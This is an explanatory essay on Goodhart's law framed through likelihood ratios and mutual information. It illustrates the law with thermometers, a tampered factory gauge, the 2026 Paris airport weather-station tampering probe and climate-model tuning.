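# Goodhart's law and information: how targeting a number can stop it telling us anything

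## What does it take for a number to carry information?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become a poor guide once someone acts to bring it to a chosen value. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the observation about the money supply in 1975. Writers have since applied it to exam results, crime figures, hospital statistics and the scores engineers use to train and compare AI systems. Here, a measure is a number that people read off a system to judge some underlying quantity, and a target is a value of the measure that someone acts to reach. Whether the law holds in a given case depends on what made the measure informative before anyone targeted it.

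Suppose a thermometer under a child's tongue shows 39 °C. This reading is informative because a healthy child would have produced a different one. Heat from the mouth warms the sensor, which changes its electrical resistance and so the number displayed. If the mouth had been two degrees cooler, the display would have shown 37. Now suppose the display is jammed at 39. The reading may still be correct, if the child happens to have a temperature of 39 °C, but the parent learns nothing from it because the thermometer would also have shown 39 for a healthy child or a glass of water. The working and jammed thermometers show the same number at 39 °C, but they would have shown different numbers at another temperature.

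### Likelihood ratios and bits

Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reading if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a reading above 38 °C occurs in 90 of every 100 feverish children and 5 of every 100 healthy ones. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of fever after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A parent who began with odds of 1 to 4 should move to 18 to 4, a probability of about 82%. A reading is evidence between two hypotheses exactly when its likelihood ratio differs from 1. For the jammed thermometer the ratio is 1, because the reading is certain either way, so the odds don't change.

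That grades a single reading. To grade the whole instrument, one averages over every reading it might give and every state the world might be in, and the result is mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For an underlying quantity X and a measure Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would coincide by chance. The answer comes out in bits, and it equals the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y.

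When someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen, an onlooker has one bit of uncertainty about the result. If the person then holds up a card that reads "heads" or "tails", the rule for choosing the card determines how much of that uncertainty the card removes.

| Rule for the card | Chance of a "heads" card if the coin is heads | Chance of a "heads" card if the coin is tails | Mutual information |
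|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches the coin | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Matches nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Always the opposite of the coin | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Always "heads" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies a second, unrelated coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the card that matches nine times in ten, each matching pair has probability 0.45 and each mismatch 0.05, compared with 0.25 for each pair by chance alone. The card therefore carries 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. The card that is always wrong carries a full bit, because anyone who knows the rule can reverse its answer. So a measure can be informative even when it is inaccurate, and the jammed thermometer gave no information even though its reading was correct for the feverish child.

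A number can carry no information about a quantity in two ways. It may never vary, like the card that always reads "heads", or it may vary independently of the quantity, like the card that copies another coin. Strictly, a constant is independent of everything, so the first case is a special case of the second, but in practice the first is much easier to detect. Anyone who watches a frozen gauge for a week will grow suspicious. If a gauge moves plausibly but has no connection to what it should track, people can discover the fault only by checking the quantity itself.

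*What Is Evidence?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, defines evidence by this dependence. An event is evidence about something if it would "happen differently" under the different possible states of that thing. A retina that ended in the same state whatever light entered it would be blind. A machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers is no help if it also beeps at the losing ones. A rock is poor evidence of whether a pair of shoes was tied, because the light reflected from the shoes leaves it much the same either way. In technical terms, Yudkowsky requires mutual information between the event and the thing in question, relative to the observer's present uncertainty about both. So an onlooker who has already seen the coin gets zero bits from even a perfect card, and no instrument can give information about a quantity with only one possible value.

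He also insists that the dependence be causal, as when light leaves the shoelace, strikes the retina, and triggers nerve impulses. People can interfere with a causal chain. Someone who wants a child's chart to show 37 can cure the fever, cool the thermometer under a tap, or write "37" on the chart. All three produce the same figure, but only curing the fever preserves the figure's dependence on the child's temperature.

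### From a remark about money to a proverb

The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked money to income and prices. Economists define "money" in several ways, such as notes and coin alone or notes and coin plus various bank deposits, and each definition is a monetary aggregate. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), Goodhart and Andrew Crockett examined in a 1970 study whether money was a leading indicator of output and prices, and at first found quite a stable relationship. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, known as competition and credit control. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of his 1975 paper), Goodhart called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

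Goodhart later gave his own account of the story, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted an intermediate variable that they could perhaps manage in order to control inflation. Each tended to choose the aggregate that had kept the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock, the property boom and bust and the swings in interest rates could explain some of this. But Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the central banks had chosen as targets. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

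At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated the observation as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation, without deeper analysis.

The evidence is only suggestive. Comparing the chosen aggregates with the rest is a sensible way to separate the effect of targeting from that of the oil shock, which hit them all. But the central banks had picked the aggregates with the best records. An outstanding record is partly luck, which does not carry over, so the chosen aggregates would be expected to decline the most even without targeting. Goodhart leaves open whether they fell to the level of the others or below it.

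McIntyre (2000) took one plausible explanation from a reference book, *Pears Cyclopaedia*: financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks can offer another that falls outside the official definition of money. Spending then continues while growth in the official measure of money slows. Slow growth in that measure, which used to be more likely when spending was weak, becomes nearly as likely when spending is strong, so its likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

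Goodhart connects this with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Goodhart thinks his own law is slightly more general, because the authorities may change their behaviour too. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may act differently themselves or ignore it when they notice a bank manipulating the outcome.

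Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed a similar law at around the same time. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably did so before Goodhart. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His law covers more than Goodhart's because it describes damage to what is being measured as well as the failure of its relationship with the measure. He thought that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they stop indicating what pupils know and also spoil the teaching.

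The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the spread of auditing through British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre credits her with a more succinct and more general form of an idea she took from Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability the year before. Strathern's example was the 2.1, the upper-second-class degree. The more universities expect everyone to get one, the worse it discriminates between students. This loss can be expressed in bits. If half of a year group gets a 2.1, knowing whether a student did can supply up to one bit about that student's ability. If 95% get one, it can supply at most about 0.29 bits.

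Strathern's proverb differs in several ways from what Goodhart wrote for Sydney. It is about a single measure, whereas Goodhart was describing a regularity, which takes two variables. It also lacks his hedge that the regularity would "tend to" collapse, and says flatly that the measure ceases to be good. (*Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* quotes Goodhart's own sentence from his 1984 book without the hedge.) Finally, "control purposes" became "target", which covers far more than steering one variable in the hope of moving another.

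In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies objects to the shortened form of the law. He points out that Goodhart worked at a central bank and could hardly have meant that targets are a bad idea in general. Any organisation too large for one manager to keep track of needs numbers that trigger action when they move out of range. On Davies's reading, the law concerns policy that relies on proxies for the "internal states of complex systems", which nobody can observe directly. It does not apply to a thermostat, which both measures and targets the temperature, or to a campaign against smallpox that counts infections. He advises targeting the thing one cares about, not whatever merely correlates with it. On this view, "teaching to the test" is a misnomer for "not testing for the outcomes you want".

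Davies is right about the history, and the missing second variable matters because a measure can only be good or bad as a measure of something. His distinction between proxies and the real thing is harder to defend. An infection count depends on which patients see a doctor and which doctors file a report, and an inflation rate depends on a list of goods. Both are much closer to the quantities they measure than a monetary aggregate is to inflation, but there are still steps between the quantity and the number, and people can act on those steps.

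*Goodhart's law*, an entry in the old wiki of the online forum LessWrong, states that an indicator which becomes a target of policy loses "the information content that would qualify it to play such a role". This is the most exact description of what is lost, though the entry gives neither an author nor a source for the phrase.

### Four ways for the relationship to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant tried to replace the proverb with something more definite. They use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they sort the cases by cause:

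- **Regressional:** whoever selects cases for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for lucky errors, so the goal turns out lower than the score suggests.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds the speed for which engineers designed a gauge and the gauge starts to read low.
- **Causal:** the person in charge intervenes on the chain between goal and proxy and thereby changes how the two are related, as when a teacher alters the marks.
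- **Adversarial:** other people, with aims of their own, act on the proxy because they know that someone will judge by it.

"Collapse" is a strong word for what happens in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. High scorers still beat the average on the goal, but by a smaller margin than on the proxy. This shortfall is the only effect they call unavoidable, since every inexact measure has it.

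### Three claims that the proverb runs together

Suppose the average mark on a school's reading test rises from 60 to 75. Better teaching may have raised every child's mark by about the same amount, in which case the children read better and the marks rank them as well as before. Or the teaching may have been so good that most of the class got the maximum mark, in which case the children read much better but the test can no longer tell most of them apart. The head may have typed 75 beside every name, in which case the marks carry no information and the children's reading hasn't changed. Or the staff may have replaced the library hour with drills on the test's word list, so that the children read worse than last year, though the marks still partly track their ability.

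The rise is the same in every version. Whether the number rose, whether it stopped carrying information and whether the goal got worse are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle another. Goodhart's law is about the loss of information, and Campbell's law adds harm to the goal. Neither law requires the number to go up, and central banks in the 1970s often could not get theirs to the value they wanted.

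In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse mathematically how selecting for high scores can separate a measure from its goal. They write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy, keep only the cases with the highest M, and examine how the correlation between M and G in those cases changes as the cutoff rises. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation falls to about zero and strong Goodhart if it turns negative. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimisation is useless in the weak regime and harmful in the strong regime, because there the expected goal falls as the score rises. Which regime applies depends largely on how common extreme discrepancies are compared with extreme values of the goal. When extreme discrepancies are much more common, they account for most of the very highest scores.

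But a measure can still be useful when its correlation with the goal vanishes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a "benign" case in which extreme values of both the goal and the discrepancy are rare. As the cutoff rises, the correlation among those who pass goes to zero while their expected goal grows without limit. The score is then almost no help in ranking those who passed, but selecting by it still greatly raises the expected goal. Correlation also captures only linear association, so a measure can have zero correlation with the goal and still carry information about it. Only zero mutual information means that it carries none.

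Anyone can see from the score alone that it went up. But to find out whether it still tracks reading, or whether the children now read worse, somebody has to check their reading in a way that the people who wanted a higher score had no reason to influence, such as a different test marked by outsiders.

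## What is lost when someone sets the reading directly?

The head teacher who types 75 beside every name hits the target in the simplest way, by setting the reading. Setting means changing a reading directly rather than through the underlying quantity. Because nothing else changes, this is the easiest case in which to work out how much information is lost.

### Seeing a reading and setting one

The standard analysis comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first presented in 1994, Pearl (2013) compared a report that someone observed a barometer reading x with a report that someone set it to x. Ordinary probability theory handles new information by conditioning, which means discarding every possibility that contradicts the information and rescaling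 the probabilities of the rest. In both reports the barometer reads x, so conditioning on that gives the same chance of a storm, even though nobody would treat the two reports as equally good evidence of one.

Pearl therefore adds a second operation, written do(X = x), for the case in which someone holds X at x by deliberate action. He draws the system as a network of arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable gets its value from its own mechanism, which depends only on its direct causes and some random disturbance. Air pressure, for example, has one arrow to the barometer and another to the weather, so

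P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) · P(reading | pressure) · P(storm | pressure)

Setting the reading directly overrides the mechanism by which pressure determines it and leaves the other mechanisms intact. This removes the middle factor, along with the arrow from pressure to barometer in the diagram.

Suppose storms come on 30% of days, and the barometer reads low before 80% of storms and on 10% of other days. A low reading then raises the probability of a storm from 30% to about 77%, but for someone who has just pushed the needle to "low", the probability stays at 30%. The same is true of any other reading set by hand. In the formula for mutual information, p(x,y) then equals p(x) · p(y) for every pair, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

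When someone sets a reading directly, we lose only the ability to infer its former causes from it. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Seeing the sprinkler on suggests that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained. We can't infer either if we turned it on ourselves, but the grass still gets wet. Pearl and Mackenzie make the same point in *The Book of Why* with smoke, which is evidence of fire when we see it but not when we make it. A false reading keeps all its effects, so if someone pushes the harbour barometer to "storm", the boats will still stay in.

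### Holding a flame to the thermometer

Someone who wants a wall thermometer to show 25 °C can hold a flame under it or turn on the heating. Either way, the thermometer correctly shows the temperature of its own sensor. But the flame sets that temperature regardless of the room's. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as one of their causal Goodhart effects, in which fixing a variable between the goal and the metric makes the two independent, just as overwriting the metric does. The heating raises the reading by warming the room. If the boiler had failed, the reading would have stayed low, so it is still informative about the room.

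The thermometer in an unheated room also gives some idea of the weather outside, and heating the room weakens that connection. In a causal diagram, an intervention cuts the arrows into whatever variable the person fixes. A measure still indicates the underlying quantity if the cut is upstream of that quantity, but not if it is between the quantity and the reading.

Philosophers and statisticians have had to settle which changes count as setting a variable. The philosopher Woodward (2007), who defines causes by what would happen under interventions, also uses the barometer. If changing the air pressure counted as an intervention on the reading, the reading and the weather would change together, and his definition would make barometers a cause of storms. He therefore restricts which changes count as interventions. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman raised a related difficulty, arguing that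 obesity's effect on mortality has no single value because it depends on whether people lose weight by diet or by exercise. Pearl replied on his blog that do(X = x) refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention on X, so the method doesn't matter. That settles what the notation means, but someone who hears that a colleague "got the thermometer to 25" still needs to know how the colleague did it.

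In April 2026, French police investigated whether someone had tampered with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the recorded temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. It had also jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April. Each jump produced the day's highest reading, which Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering.

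Forum users suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a cordless hair dryer, but investigators had confirmed neither when Michigan Public published *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The humidity reading plunged at about the time of the second temperature jump. This is consistent with heat near the sensor, because warming air without adding water lowers its relative humidity. Someone who only altered the temperature record would probably have left the humidity alone. A gust of warm, dry air could also have produced both changes, but the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

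### A gauge that someone alters half the time

People who alter readings seldom alter all of them. Manheim and Garrabrant note that when a teacher changes only some of the marks, the marks as a whole become less useful but still have some use.

A gauge shows "fault" or "OK" for each machine in a factory. Half the machines are faulty, and the gauge is right 90% of the time for both kinds. An operator who would like to see fewer faults then changes half of all "fault" readings to "OK", picking them at random. For 200 machines, the results are:

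| Reading | Faulty machines | Sound machines | Chance that the reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault", before the changes | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| "OK", before the changes | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| "Fault", after the changes | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| "OK", after the changes | 55 | 95 | 63% |

The untouched gauge supplies 0.531 bits, the same as the card that matched the coin nine times in ten. To find what the altered gauge supplies, we average the uncertainty left by its two readings, weighted by how often each appears. A reading that is right with probability p leaves −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits of uncertainty. A quarter of the readings are "fault" and leave 0.469 bits, and three quarters are "OK" and leave 0.948 bits, so the average is 0.828 bits. The uncertainty was 1 bit before the reading, so the altered gauge supplies only 0.172 bits.

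Only the "OK" readings have become less informative. A "fault" reading is still nine times as likely from a faulty machine as from a sound one (0.90 / 0.10 before, 0.45 / 0.05 now), because the operator removed true and false alarms in the same proportion. An "OK" used to be nine times as likely from a sound machine as from a faulty one, but is now only about 1.7 times as likely (0.95 / 0.55), because the 50 extra "OK" readings came mostly from faulty machines. A manager who knows what the operator is doing should still send a mechanic to every "fault", and should put little trust in an "OK". More generally, when someone pushes readings towards a target, only the readings that hit the target lose their value as evidence.

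The effect grows with the share of readings that the operator changes:

| Share of "fault" readings changed | Chance that a "fault" is right | Chance that an "OK" is right | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 83% | 0.424 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 63% | 0.172 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 52% | 0.028 bits |
| All | no such readings | 50% | 0 |

Changing just a tenth of the "fault" readings destroys a fifth of the information, and changing half destroys two thirds. Even when the operator changes 90% of them, the remaining "fault" readings are as reliable as before, but they make up only one reading in twenty.

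Changing half the "fault" readings also halves the reported fault rate, from 50% to 25%, while the number of faulty machines stays at 100. The tampering itself doesn't make the machines worse, but it causes harm if mechanics repair only the machines the gauge flags, because they will then leave 55 faulty machines running instead of 10.

### The uninformed observer and the misled one

These figures assume that the observer knows the operator's habit. If the operator changes every "fault" to "OK", this observer learns nothing from the gauge, and her estimate stays at 50%. An observer who doesn't know the habit is misled, because she still treats each "OK" as 90% reliable. If the operator changes half the "fault" readings, this second observer approves 150 machines and expects 15 of them to be faulty, but 55 are.

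The misled observer would do better to ignore the gauge. One way to score her is by surprise, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability she gave to the true outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who ignores the gauge and says 50% every time scores 1 bit per machine. The misled observer averages 1.10 bits, while someone who knows the operator's habit averages 0.83. If the operator changes every "fault" reading, the misled observer's score worsens to 1.74. Mutual information doesn't capture this harm because it can't fall below zero. It measures how much the readings reduce uncertainty, on average, for someone who knows how they are produced.

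Pilots and air traffic controllers at the Paris airport were among those at risk of being misled. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, told Insurance Journal that they rely on the station's data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, on 19 April, but observers who don't suspect a reading have no reason to look for a replacement.

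Most observers think a reading may have been set directly. Pearl handles this by giving the reading one extra cause, which is either "idle" or do(x). When it is "idle", the reading follows its usual causes, and when it is do(x), the reading is x regardless of those causes.

Even a small chance of tampering can make a high thermometer reading much weaker evidence of fever. If there is a 5% chance that a child, feverish or not, has warmed the thermometer on a radiator, high readings occur in 90.5% of feverish children instead of 90%, and in 9.75% of healthy ones instead of 5%. This cuts the likelihood ratio from 18 to about 9.3. A parent who began with odds of 1 to 4 that the child had a fever should now put the probability at 70% after a high reading, instead of 82%. If the chance of tampering is 20%, the ratio falls to 3.8 and the probability to 49%. A given chance of tampering weakens a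 high reading more when the instrument's false alarms are rarer, because tampering then accounts for a larger share of the high readings in healthy children. A low reading keeps its old likelihood ratio, because warming the thermometer doesn't produce low readings.

Measuring the underlying quantity independently removes the problem. In Pearl's framework, an observer who knows both a reading and its direct causes will make the same predictions about everything else whether or not someone set the reading. For example, a forecaster who has measured the air pressure independently will make the same forecast whether or not someone has tampered with the barometer.

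### What the setter wants and knows

When someone sets a reading directly, the things that used to determine it no longer affect it. It now depends on the person who set it, so it can be evidence about that person. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) describes a program that infers people's plans from their actions. In one example, a user's first action leaves two plans equally likely, at 67% each (she may be pursuing both). If she then takes a step that only one of the plans requires, the program concludes that she is following that plan. If the program takes the step for her, its estimate stays at 67%, because the step is no longer evidence of what she wants.

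In Paris, the suspicion of tampering turned attention from the weather to the people who had gained from the reading. Michigan Public reported that an anonymous trader bet $119 that the temperature would pass about 18 °C on 15 April and made a $21,398 profit. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and the trader later deleted the account. This doesn't prove that the trader went near the sensor. But if someone did set the reading, looking at who had a motive is more likely to explain it than studying that day's weather.

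An observer can sometimes also learn about the underlying quantity, because the reading someone chose to set may reflect what they knew about it. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch, 2013) gives a method for inferring people's beliefs from their actions, then using those beliefs to infer facts that the observer cannot see. The method assumes that people act rationally on what they believe.

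In the factory gauge example, the operator changed readings at random. An operator who knows which machines are faulty could instead change 50 "fault" readings, all from faulty machines. Then 40 of the 50 remaining "fault" readings are right, so their likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 4, and the gauge supplies only 0.091 bits. If the operator hides all 90 true alarms, the ten that remain all come from sound machines, and anyone who knows this can take "fault" as proof that a machine is sound. An operator who changes only the ten false alarms raises the information to 0.758 bits, more than the untouched gauge supplied. Readings that miss the target are therefore sure to keep their credibility only if the setter's choice of which to change does not depend on the true state. When the operator inspects the machines first, the readings also depend on what the operator found, so they may carry more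 information than before or less.

### Decoupled from what?

In an online discussion of Goodhart's law, one participant described the main problem this way: once an indicator is decoupled from the state of the world, it stops reflecting changes in that state. People want a thermometer to track temperature because this helps them predict what will happen, and their predictions suffer when it doesn't. The emphasis on change is useful because a jammed thermometer may happen to show the right temperature, but it won't register when the temperature changes.

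Another participant replied that "state of the world" is too broad, because nobody looks at a thermometer to learn about the entire world, and a thermometer is part of the world and so cannot be decoupled from it. This reply is correct, because holding a flame to the thermometer separates the reading from the room's temperature but makes it depend closely on what the person holding the lighter does.

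*A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning* (2013), a paper on how programs can plan under uncertainty, gives a similar example set in a workshop. Flaws and blemishes in a part are correlated, so a program that inspects the part for blemishes also gets indirect evidence about flaws. Painting the part destroys the correlation. After that, an inspection still gives the program information about blemishes, but no new information about flaws.

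## What does a model show after it has been tuned to give the expected answer?

Someone who tunes a model adjusts its assumptions, rather than editing its output directly, until the output matches a chosen value. Each adjustment may be reasonable by itself, so it is harder to judge how good the match is as evidence than to see that a thermometer held over a flame doesn't measure the temperature of the room.

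Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes an argument built the same way. An auctioneer is selling two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, give weak evidence of which one it is. A "clever arguer" offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B hires him. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

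The arguments he adds don't make the conclusion better evidence. If the diamond had been in box A, the owner of B might still have paid more, and the sheet would have ended with the same sentence. The sentence is evidence of who bid more. It may also be weak evidence about the diamond, if owners with a good case are more willing to pay, but that was true before he wrote any arguments. By contrast, someone who lists every sign on both boxes and then writes "85% likely to be B" would have written a different figure if the signs had been different.

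The signs on the arguer's list are real, but they are weaker evidence because he searched for them. Suppose ten independent signs each point to the right box 60% of the time. If three signs picked at random all point to B, their likelihood ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4. An arguer who searches all ten for three that point to B will succeed 99% of the time if B holds the diamond and 83% of the time if it doesn't, so his three signs have a ratio of only about 1.2.

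When a scientist adjusts a model until it reproduces a known result, we can again ask how likely the match was if the model was wrong.

### How climate modellers tune

Climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid, typically with 25 to 300 km between points, and calculate how air and water move across it. Most clouds are much smaller than this spacing, so modellers use approximate formulas for their average effect. These formulas contain parameters, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall out of a cloud, and observations are often consistent with a wide range of values. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) defines tuning as estimating these parameters to reduce the mismatch between the model's results and particular observations.

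Some tuning is hard to avoid. An error of 1 watt per square metre in the modelled balance between incoming and outgoing energy typically shifts the global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but that figure is uncertain by several watts, so theory and observation of clouds cannot determine the balance closely enough. Of the 23 modelling centres that Hourdin and colleagues surveyed in 2014, 22 adjusted parameters to get properties such as this balance right. The practice continues, though Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, use emulators, which are fast statistical imitations of the full model, for part of the work.

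The centres disagreed much more about how much the warming of roughly 1 K since the start of the industrial era should matter in model development. People often judge a climate model by whether it reproduces this warming, but Hourdin and colleagues point out that it can become a target because developers know the desired result. In the survey, 35% of centres rated it as very important or decisive, while 30% would not consider it at all. Some think developers should not tune to the temperature record, so that it remains an independent check, while others think it would be foolish to ignore such a valuable observation.

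A team that means to ignore the record may still tune to it. It may stop adjusting a sensitive parameter once the warming looks right, or leave out a poorly understood process because the model does well without it. Held (2016), a climate modeller at the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, asks whether a team has also tuned its model implicitly if it gets a good match at the first attempt and looks no further. He thinks it reasonable to assume some tuning, implicit if not explicit, in any model that fits the record well.

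### From 7 K to 2.8 K

*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) gives an unusually frank account of deliberately tuning the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's climate model, in Hamburg, to match the warming record. The model's previous version had a climate sensitivity of 3.5 K, meaning that the modelled Earth would eventually warm by 3.5 K if carbon dioxide doubled, and it already warmed more than the real Earth did over the twentieth century. The team then corrected several programming errors in the atmospheric part, and the sensitivity rose to about 7 K. Low tropical clouds now dissipated quickly as the modelled temperature rose, so they reflected less sunlight back to space.

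The team did not want to restore the errors, and at the time it had no adjustable aerosol cooling to offset the extra warming, so it decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 K. It would not have accepted more than 4 K, and probably not less than 2 K. A full test of sensitivity takes weeks or months, so the modellers used a shortcut that finished overnight. They ran the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea surface 4 K warmer, and compared how much energy escaped to space.

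The most effective adjustment was to the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. Sensitivity later gradually rose again to nearly 5 K, and the team lowered it with other cloud settings, some of which involved compromises over sea ice and tropical rainfall. The final model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 K. In 100 simulations of the period since 1850, its average warming followed the observed record very closely.

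Mauritsen and Roeckner rightly call the match excellent, but it is weak evidence that 2.8 K is right because they had already rejected the versions they expected to fail. A measure can also mislead developers while they build a model. In this case, correcting the errors improved the model's physics but would have made its warming less realistic. Hourdin and colleagues describe this as a general hazard, because when earlier tuning has offset one error with another, removing either can make the fit worse. A team that went by the fit alone might then keep the error.

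### Different models, the same warming

Net warming depends on sensitivity and on forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to outside influences. Scientists know the positive forcing from greenhouse gases fairly well. Aerosols, small particles from sources such as industry, mostly cool the Earth, partly by changing clouds, but the size of this cooling is much less certain.

In *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, Kiehl (2007) investigated why models with very different sensitivities all reproduced the observed warming. He compared nine full climate models and two simpler ones, according to excerpts in *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on the blog Climate Audit. Their total forcing from human activity varied by a factor of two, and the models with high sensitivity had low forcing. Much of the difference came from the values used for aerosols,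 which varied threefold across the models.

This pattern could arise if developers had chosen aerosol values, or kept models with suitable ones, with the warming record in mind. It does not prove that they did. Hourdin and colleagues note that there are other explanations and that a later generation of models showed the pattern less clearly. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing in the generation after Kiehl's, and thought it unlikely to be due to chance.

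Held gives an example from his own laboratory, where colleagues ran three versions of one model that differed mainly in how much water a cloud must hold before its droplets merge into rain. This difference altered how much aerosols cooled the climate, and therefore how much it warmed over the century. The setting that best matched the temperature record was not the one that direct observations of clouds supported.

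### What the match constrains

A toy model makes it possible to calculate what such a match is worth. Let

warming = sensitivity × (3 − aerosol cooling)

where 3 is the greenhouse forcing in watts per square metre and sensitivity is the warming in kelvins for each watt of net forcing. Suppose that sensitivity is either 0.5 or 1.0 and aerosol cooling either 1 or 2, and that all four combinations are equally likely. The last column gives the warming if greenhouse forcing doubles to 6 while aerosol cooling stays the same.

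| Sensitivity | Aerosol cooling | Warming so far | Warming after forcing doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 K | 2.5 K |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 K | 2.0 K |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 K | 5.0 K |
| 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 K | 4.0 K |

Thermometers show that the world has warmed by 1.0 K. A modeller who believes in low sensitivity (0.5) can match this by setting the cooling to 1, and one who believes in high sensitivity (1.0) can do so by setting it to 2. Both models reproduce the past warming exactly, but their forecasts differ by 1.5 K. The match gives no information about sensitivity alone, which is still equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.0.

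The observation does rule out two of the four combinations, so uncertainty about the pair falls from 2 bits to 1. Anyone who knew the aerosol cooling could now work out the sensitivity, which was not possible before the observation. Knutti similarly thinks people should treat the observed warming as a constraint on combinations of parameters in the real models, and no longer as an independent verification of a finished model. On this reading, the correlation that Kiehl found is expected, and it is a problem only for people who take the models' agreement with the observed warming for a successful prediction.

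The timing of warming can help distinguish between combinations of climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling that produce the same total warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple model to estimate what would have happened if they had kept a sensitivity of 7 K. With their usual aerosol cooling, which peaked at 0.65 watts per square metre, the simulated Earth warmed by about 0.5 K too much. Raising the cooling to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total, but made the simulated temperature too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so the two could not cancel at every date.

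### Can the same data tune a model and confirm it?

Many scientists and philosophers hold that data used to build a hypothesis cannot also support it. Philosophers call this requirement use-novelty and a breach of it double-counting. Mayo (2014), a philosopher of statistics, traces the idea to work by Alan Musgrave and John Worrall in the 1970s. She describes the suspect procedure as using data to construct or select a hypothesis that fits them, then using them "again" as evidence for it. A chapter of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, applied the requirement to climate models. The chapter concluded that if modellers have tuned a model to an observation, agreement with that observation "cannot be used to build confidence in that model".

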